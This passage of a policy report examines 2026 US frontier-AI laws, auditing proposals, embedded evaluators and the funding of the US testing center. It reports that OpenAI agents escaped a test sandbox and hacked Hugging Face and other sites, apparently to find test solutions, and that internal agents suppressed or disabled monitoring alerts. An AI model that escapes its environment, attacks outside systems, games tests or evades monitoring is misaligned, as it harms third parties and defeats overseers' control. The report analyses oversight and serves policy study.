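The research lab may have a model as dangerous as the large company's, but its revenue is far below $500 million, so it doesn't need a safety framework or a catastrophic risk assessment. It has to publish only the basic report when it releases a model, and not even that if it only uses the model internally. It must report critical safety incidents, but neither state can fine it under these laws for failing to. If a company with large revenues controlled the lab, that revenue would count toward the threshold and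 the lab would face the full duties. An investor's revenue wouldn't count unless the investor controlled the lab.

The revenue test also introduces a delay. If the lab launches a popular product in February 2027 and earns $3 billion by December, it doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test avoids this delay. California could prevent it by covering any frontier developer that exceeds either the revenue threshold or a spending threshold.

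The open-weight developer trained its model with 4 × 10^25 operations and lets anyone download it, after which nobody can recall it. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the training run cost about $28 million in compute. The developer's revenue would make it a large company under both state laws, but they don't apply because its model is below their compute threshold. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so the AI Office could still supervise the developer. If the developer distilled its model from a much larger one, the training compute may understate what the model can do.

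Whether the laws cover a company that modifies another company's model depends on whose compute counts. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, adds 10^24 of its own and removes the safeguards. SB 53 counts both the original training and later modifications toward the threshold for a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach that threshold. The modifier used only a hundredth of the threshold, so it is probably not a frontier developer. Counting the original developer's compute as well would impose duties on every small firm that slightly adapts a frontier model, which the legislature said it wanted to avoid. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for modifiers of 3 × 10^25 operations, which this company would not have reached either.

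Both laws are best suited to regulating companies that are already rich. Adding a spending test would extend them to the research lab, but not to the open-weight developer or the modifier.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the reporting rules in practice. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in software. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, summarized in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for the test's solutions. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test.

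Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to tell California. SB 53 recognizes only these critical safety incidents:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
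- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but the accounts of the attack mention no injuries, and five datasets fall far short of $1 billion in damage. The state would therefore have to rely on deception. The exception for tests may not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But an agent can leave its environment through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. The state would have to show that the agents misled OpenAI, for instance by hiding their actions from its monitoring system, and that this demonstrated a greater risk of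 catastrophe.

If the attack did qualify, OpenAI had 15 days to report it, starting no later than 21 July, so the report was due by 5 August. New York's 72-hour rule, which was not yet in force, would have required a report by 24 July. SB 53 keeps these reports confidential, so the public can't easily check whether California received one. OpenAI did file incident reports with the European Commission, whose Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and does not require an injury.

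Some of OpenAI's other incidents fit the wording on deception better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this by deceiving the company during ordinary work, California would mainly still have to determine whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. On 20 September, another agent escaped its environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but people didn't intervene for two more hours, while the run continued. That shows poor control, but the escape alone is not a reportable incident under SB 53.

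The complaint also mentions Australian government websites, the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. One of the Australian cases involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Even if an agent had read patients' records there, SB 53 would not have required a report unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. A privacy breach is not a bodily injury, and in most cases it does not amount to $1 billion in property damage. Any report OpenAI filed would have gone to an emergency office in California. The law lets that office pass reports to American authorities but doesn't mention foreign governments or require developers to warn victims.

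OpenAI said in November that it had notified the affected organizations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. That notice was important for Australia because a government can't investigate an intrusion it doesn't know about.

New York's lawmakers originally wrote a broader definition. The first version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, used the term "safety incident" for certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. According to Mondaq, one such event was a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, and some of the smaller escapes might have too. By adopting California's definition, New York simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states but gave up these early warnings.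 A legislature could restore them by requiring reports of any unauthorized attack on an outside computer, whether or not anyone was hurt.

Without such a duty, officials had to ask for the information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it had joined a group of 15 states seeking answers about the breach. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. International Business Times UK points out that the higher figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

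Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the claims as public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. California can use that law against a business that breaks other statutes, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case.

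A practical reason to use these older laws is that SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek fines from a developer but doesn't provide for a court order to change how it tests its models. Bonta is asking for such an order, along with any profits from the alleged practices and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000. SB 53 could have supported larger fines if Bonta proved that OpenAI had broken its own framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

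OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta's office says OpenAI still has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents.

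## 2025–2026: Auditors, embedded evaluators and continuous supervision

California and New York require large developers to describe how they manage severe risks, but neither law provides for on-site checks. When California's Attorney General wanted to know how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents, he had to subpoena the company. A state with few technical staff can check developers more closely by requiring them to hire private auditors, persuading them to host outside evaluators, or assigning a team of public officials to each company. Illinois chose to require auditors in July 2026, and in September California created a scheme for vetting them.

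### A market for regulators

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains how this "regulatory market" would work. The government would decide what results it wants, and the licensed companies would work out what developers have to do to achieve them. Every developer would have to sign up with one of these companies or face penalties.

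For example, the government might require that a model give a terrorist group no more help in building a biological weapon than existing tools do. A licensed regulator would design tests for this, run them on its clients' models and tell the clients what to change. If a competing regulator found a cheaper or more reliable test, developers could switch to that regulator.

Hadfield thinks this would correct two faults in current AI rules. Governments have let companies and industry-led standards bodies decide how much risk is acceptable, when she thinks governments should decide that themselves. Governments have also failed to tell developers exactly what to test, because the science hardly exists. A market would give private investors a reason to pay for that science.

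The closest existing body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve those rules. FINRA has no competitors, whereas Hadfield wants several private regulators so that the government can revoke one's license without leaving its clients unregulated. A private regulator could attract clients by being lenient, but it would lose all of them if the government found out. She therefore expects private regulators to be no more prone to capture than public ones, and possibly less.

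This argument depends on the government noticing poor work. With self-driving cars it could compare accident rates, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the clients of a careful regulator have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a lax one have a 1 percent chance. After five years, the careful regulator would have a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record, and the lax one would have a 95 percent chance. The government would have to examine the regulators' tests instead, which requires people who understand them.

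### Ball's liability shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that met the standards could not be sued for harm that users did with its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

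Ball regards this immunity as good policy as well as an incentive to join. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its network, and he thinks general-purpose AI should be treated similarly. Otherwise, he argues, judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards case by case. He also points out that only about half of the money awarded in American injury suits reaches the victims. But his outline offers victims of misuse no other source of compensation.

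Under Ball's plan, developers would remain liable for what their models do while the developers themselves are using them. One of his examples is a model that escapes from its test environment and defrauds people. Hugging Face could presumably still have sued OpenAI over the July attack under this plan.

Ball proposes a collective penalty to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient private body. If the commission revokes a body's license for negligence, all its clients lose their immunity, even those that did nothing wrong. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid negligent bodies. But the commission might hesitate to use this power. If one body had certified the three largest developers, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits at once.

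Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, likes the general idea but doubts that immunity is enough of an incentive. A developer that expects its next model to transform the world may not care about later lawsuits and could opt out. Leicht thinks many of the worst outcomes would come from such cases. Hadfield's mandatory version avoids this problem, but another of his objections applies to both versions. Developers could persuade the government that their most capable models are too sensitive to show to private companies. If the government instead imposed strict security requirements on the private bodies, few new ones could afford to enter the market.

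### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much outsiders can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, auditors mostly take the company's word for how it works, while at the highest they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
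|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Skills that take sophisticated methods to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Some of the system's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
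| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, detailed computing records, internal messages about safety | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, the chips themselves, and facilities at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are rough guesses. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 audits could be ready by mid-year. With enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They think AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

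The hypothetical developer that stops every test after one hour, when its model needs fifteen, shows the difference between the lower levels. An AAL-1 auditor could easily miss the time limit. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests, but exact repeats would give the same reassuring result, so the auditor would have to run different ones. This is why Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors choose their own methods and be able to widen an audit when they find something unexpected.

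They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An accurate audit of a well-guarded public chatbot can still mislead if the company uses a riskier model internally or stores its weights carelessly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an audit limited to released products would not have covered the test.

Audits also go out of date, because a company can change a model's instructions, filters or tools after the auditors leave without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's management once or twice a year, checking again after a major release or incident, and automatically monitoring the parts most likely to change. An audit certificate would lapse when the facts it was based on changed.

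Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that already test AI models or could sell audits, including Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions. They have a stake in more auditing, but they also know better than most what a short test can miss.

### Illinois requires audits

When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to regulate large frontier developers and the first to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill had passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

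The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the laws in California and New York. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. A company that first becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

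The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, and it doesn't need a license. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it, and can hire a different one the next year. The audit rules don't limit the share of its income an auditor may earn from one client, or require a waiting period before an auditor's employee can join the developer.

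Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company can require that they read sensitive material only on its premises, and can restrict their notes and copies. The Act doesn't specify whether they may run their own tests on a model or interview staff. If they only read documents, the audit would not meet even AAL-1, which includes independent testing.

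The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. But the company still writes its own framework. If the framework calls for one-hour tests and the company ran them, the auditor could report full compliance.

Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still black out trade secrets and security details, so officials may be unable to read the evidence behind an important finding. The auditor could know much more about the company than the state does, even though only the state can punish the company.

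Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. The maximum first fine would be about the price of an AAL-2 audit, so a company might lose little money by skipping its first audit.

The Act also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, if its audit requirements are at least as strict. Congress has been considering one that would include federal licenses for auditors.

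### California vets auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems and models. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, announcing the signing of his bill, describes a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency that takes effect on 1 January. It includes requirements meant to ensure that IVOs have appropriate expertise.

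Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 is closely connected to Ball's proposal. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) summarizes an early version that might have protected developers of certified models in civil suits, much as Ball suggested.

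Legislators also considered giving the state a larger role. A California State Assembly committee paper describes a version of the bill in which a state commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors to apply. The lower standard would have covered compliance with California law, and the higher one would have rewarded systems that substantially exceeded it. The title of the enacted law no longer mentions a commission.

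Illinois and California have each adopted part of what Hadfield proposed. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but doesn't license the auditors, while California has standards for auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire them. A developer could meet Illinois's requirement with an auditor from California's registry or with one that California would reject. Illinois legislators could close this gap with a short amendment that accepts only registered auditors.

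### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training, internal use and release, whereas a yearly auditor may arrive months after the company has made its decisions. This helps when the danger comes from models that have not been released to customers.

California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only some of the occasions when it lost control of its agents. An evaluator with access to the company's incident records could have noticed this much earlier than the state. The evaluator's contract would have determined whether anyone outside the company heard about it.

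Contracts between AI developers and outside evaluators have often favored the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that companies negotiate a separate, confidential agreement with each evaluator and can influence when the work takes place, what it covers and what is published. Some don't disclose who their evaluators are. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends a standard for evaluation agreements, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

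The description of AAL-3 suggests what access an embedded evaluator would need. Auditors at that level can examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant, read internal messages about safety, and review important decisions as the company makes them. An evaluator who works in the company's offices but has none of these rights may learn less than an AAL-2 auditor.

Evaluators also can't stop anything unless the company lets them. OpenAI allegedly let a training run continue for two hours after an agent's escape in September. An embedded evaluator could have objected during that time, but only the company could have ended the run. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company can withdraw an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding. A law could prevent this by guaranteeing evaluators a fixed term and the right to report dangers directly to a public authority.

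### Supervisors assigned to one company

In banking and nuclear power, public officials with legal powers do this work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had dedicated teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups.

Bank supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. Large banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading these. They mainly judge whether a bank has a sound process for managing its risks. If an answer seems inadequate, they examine the underlying data. This freedom to choose what to investigate makes supervision harder to game than a fixed annual checklist. Because the same people watch the same bank for years, they also notice when something changes.

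A supervisor of AI developers could work similarly, starting with the evidence that the company's own safety team uses and repeating a test when the result is surprising. Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), suggests also giving supervisors the power to prohibit, delay, modify or reverse the release of a model. Supervisors could work mostly from their own offices, as Britain's bank supervisors do, but they should probably examine a model's weights on the company's premises, because making another copy would increase the risk of theft.

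This kind of supervision is expensive per company, so it only makes sense where accidents could do great harm and there are few companies to supervise. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI. A government that assigned 15 to 20 supervisors to each of six developers would need 90 to 120 in total. That is more than the 72 people in the EU AI Office's safety and compliance teams, and about as many as the technical staff of Britain's institute. If each supervisor cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $27–36 million, or $4.5–6 million per developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that private auditors would charge roughly the same for AAL-3. The developers could pay through a compulsory fee, as regulated financial companies usually do.

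The main obstacle is therefore recruitment rather than money. Supervisors also can't read everything a large company produces, so they depend on its staff to select and summarize information, and people who want to hide something can discuss it in person.

Close contact also makes capture more likely. Supervisors may hope for a better-paid job at the company, or gradually adopt its view of what is reasonable. Since much of their work is confidential, outsiders may not notice. Wills lists remedies from banking, such as moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. But when supervisors move often, their detailed knowledge of each company leaves with them.

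### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a warning about private auditors. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities given that rating in 2006.

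The agencies had competitors and SEC recognition, much as licensed AI auditors would. Competition made the problem worse, because an agency that raised its standards could lose business to a rival. The SEC did not revoke the recognition of any of the three largest agencies. This is evidence against relying on the threat of revocation, which is central to both Hadfield's and Ball's proposals.

Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result would not have solved this problem, because an auditor who is paid the same for a good or bad report still wants the next contract. Accounting firms often limit their dependence on any one client by keeping each below 10 or 15 percent of their income. Staying below 15 percent takes at least seven clients of equal size. There may be only three to six American companies at the frontier, and auditors would have to share them, so a specialized firm could not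 meet this limit without other kinds of work. A large accounting firm could meet it easily but would have to bring in most of the technical expertise.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers in either direction, and that standard contracts make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a body that inspects the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

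AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditors. The simplest arrangement would be for developers to pay a compulsory fee to a public body, which then chooses and pays the auditors. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea. New York will collect fees from large developers to fund its new office, and a state with a similar system could add auditing to it without much new administration.

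The same arrangement would help with embedded evaluators, whose independence is doubtful as long as the developer hosting them also selects them. Public supervisors don't depend on a developer for their next contract, though they may still hope to work for one later.

### What the state still has to know

Hadfield accepts that a regulatory market works only if the government can oversee the private regulators effectively. She expects this oversight to require different, and perhaps less, expertise than regulating developers directly. There would be fewer companies to oversee, they would depend on their licenses, and the government could demand whatever data it wanted. The private regulators would also have a reason to report competitors that misrepresented a risk.

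But someone in the government has to be able to tell a good test from a poor one. That takes at least a few people who have tested frontier models themselves, and they need practice. They could get it by repeating a completed audit from time to time. At the estimated price of AAL-2, repeating one audit a year would cost a government around $1 million. Auditors who knew their work might be repeated would also have a reason to be careful.

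Leicht thinks the government needs more than that, because it may one day have to stop a dangerous model before its release. To recognize such a model, officials have to be familiar with ordinary ones, so they would do much of the same work as private auditors. He considers this duplication acceptable but worries that it won't last. If private auditors handle everyday problems, politicians may see little reason to pay for a public team that seems to do the same thing, and the team's skills could decline before anyone needs them.

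Private auditing could also make public hiring harder. Auditors, developers and governments all recruit from a small group of experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies. A public body that pays less than an audit firm may lose its best testers to the firms it oversees.

Illinois's audit rules don't let the state approve a developer's choice of auditor, demand the auditor's working papers or repeat the auditor's tests. The state would first need staff who could use such powers, and it has until the first mandatory audits begin in 2028 to hire them.

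## 2025–2026: The American testing center, its budget and its independence

The US government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Department of Commerce. In 2026 two of its directors left within about three months, the center stopped publishing its assessments of models, and President Trump gave other agencies control of a new classified testing process.

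The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The center's staff can test unreleased models only because developers let them. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden years, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

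### From safety to national security

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and turned its work toward national security and foreign AI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, lists Lutnick's requests in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. He asked the center to sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead tests for national security risks, search models for backdoors (hidden ways into a system), compare American AI with its rivals, and argue against unnecessary foreign regulation. A month later the White House's AI Action Plan recommended 15 tasks for the center, from testing models for chemical and biological risks to helping run hackathons. The center had 20 to 30 full-time employees, or at most two per task.

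The center continued to publish technical work under its new mission. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026. Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, credits the center with finding significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models and helping American businesses avoid them. Anyone can download those models, so the center could test them without the company's permission.

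Such reports are politically easy to publish because they criticize a foreign rival. Publishing a finding that an American company's new model was dangerous would be a harder test of the center's independence.

### What a capable center would cost

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in 2026 what the center would need to do its work. It argued that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had caught the government unprepared. Weeks after the model's release, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and other essential systems, still had no access to it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was already testing the model, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026).

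The center had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. To reach that total, the Institute for Progress counted $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, because the loan was spread over two years. The institute estimated that a limited center would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million.

To reach these figures, the Institute for Progress translated the tasks from Lutnick's announcement and the AI Action Plan into staff, computing and other costs. It consulted people at leading evaluation organizations and compared its numbers with staffing at similar bodies, including Britain's institute. For the equipped center, it divided the work into four parts:

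- bringing AI experts into government, at $3.5 million
- developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million
- monitoring the field and running evaluations, at $13.7 million
- sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry, at $10.2 million.

These add up to $52 million. At $350,000 per employee, that would pay for about 149 people. The estimate then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, 10 percent of staff costs for overhead, and a further 10 percent for contracts and 8 percent for computing, both calculated on staff costs plus overhead. With 25 support workers, the total would be

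174 × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $79 million.

The published figure of "up to $84M" is a little higher than this simple estimate, probably because it allows for more leadership or support staff. Computing accounts for less than $6 million of it, and most of the money would go to staff, as in Britain.

The Institute for Progress estimated the $350,000 cost per employee by taking $195,200, the highest salary on the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplying it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. It used the same figure for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The multiplier already includes NIST's internal operating costs, so the additional 10 percent for overhead may count some of them twice.

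Even so, the formula's result is close to the administration's budget request for 2027. The formula gives about $454,000 per employee, including overhead, contracts and computing. The request would add $16.05 million and 34 posts, or about $472,000 per post.

At $350,000 each, $15 million would pay for at most 42 full posts if the center spent nothing on contracts or computing. If it spent the same shares of its budget on contracts and computing as in the estimate, it could afford 33.

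A limited center could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it could do little to help intelligence agencies decide what to look for abroad. A well-equipped center could test more models more often and help set up a network through which banks, utilities and other companies would warn each other of AI-enabled attacks.

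The weakest assumption is that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free the engineers who built them for other work. That seems doubtful, because OpenAI's models solved Britain's Zero Energy test the first time it was used. If a center had to replace its hardest tests every few months, it would need to keep those engineers, and even $84 million could be too little.

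Running the tests also takes more labor than it may seem. Testers have to experiment with tools and instructions to bring out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether a faulty question caused it to fail. Agents are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to test them, told AP for *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

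### The comparison with Britain

An $84 million center would have about the same budget as Britain's institute. The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That looks too high, because American federal spending is about four times British government spending, and four times a British budget of $80 million is around $320 million. The Institute for Progress presumably started from a higher British figure.

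Scaling by the size of the budget also isn't a good guide to what testing costs, because the United States doesn't need four times as many people as Britain to examine the same model. It may need more people for the center's other jobs, such as advising many more federal agencies, but the list of tasks is a better basis for estimating how many.

The Institute for Progress was not neutral, since in April it signed a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that urged Congress to increase funding for NIST and the center. But others reached similar figures. The America First Policy Institute, which wants the center to help American companies compete, recommends $50–100 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, expects the center to need close to $100 million.

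### The money for 2027

In April 2026, the administration asked Congress for $27 million for the center for fiscal year 2027, which began that October. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) reports that $5 million of the increase was for researching frontier models and publishing evaluations of them. Two months after the request, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing such evaluations.

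The $27 million is a request, and Congress decides what the center gets. In November, AP still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year. The request would also cut NIST's total budget by more than half, to $854 million, mainly by removing one-time projects and ending a program that helps smaller manufacturers. The Institute for Progress had suggested that NIST could move money to the center from its main research account, but the request would shrink that account too.

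Obernolte has a separate bill, H.R. 9363, to establish the center in law. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously in June with $20 million a year. Obernolte had proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly what the center would need.

The table applies the Institute for Progress's formula to these sums. The last column sets aside money for overhead, contracts and computing.

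| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Posts if all the money pays for staff | Posts after other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for 2026 | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 42 | 33 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million | Limited center | 74 | 57 |
| $27 million | Administration's request for 2027 | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million | Equipped center | 240 | 184 |

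A larger budget would let the center hire more people but not pay most of them much more. The America First Policy Institute estimates that the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000, more than twice the top of the general federal pay scale. Officials may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Obernolte's committee in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". He wants it to attract experts for "tours of duty", short periods in government between private jobs. This plan is realistic about pay, but testers who soon return to industry may go easy on a future employer.

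### Two directors in three months

In April 2026, within days of Collin Burns's arrival as the center's new director, the White House asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had just realized Burns once worked for Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reports that some officials attributed the dismissal to the administration's feud with the company.

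An official who tests a former employer's models has a possible conflict of interest. Such officials are usually required to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. Banning them would be hard to do consistently, because others on the center's staff have worked at frontier AI companies and Britain's institute also hired its leaders from the industry. If the officials who blamed the feud were right, the center's director could lose the job because the government disliked a company, regardless of the quality of the director's work.

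Chris Fall, who had managed science programs at the Department of Energy, took over later in April. In May he called independent and rigorous measurement essential to understanding frontier AI. He resigned on 20 July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason (Reuters, *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*). A department official said the appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while looking for a permanent one, and he still held both jobs in November.

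AP also reports that staff have left the center but doesn't say how many. On a team of 20 to 30, losing even a few people could mean that nobody remaining knows how to run a particular kind of test.

### Classified tests and an order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Budd's letter, the order directed the Secretary of the Treasury and the heads of the NSA and CISA to create a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also directed them to decide at what point a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

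Under Biden's compute threshold, a developer could work out in advance whether the order covered its model. If coverage depends on the results of secret tests, the developer can't know until the government has tested the model.

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The Journal's sources also said the White House had made the center take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The center continued to test models for other parts of the government. But a presidential memo on national security left it out of a section on AI threats, and some officials complained that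 the order had given its work to a new group.

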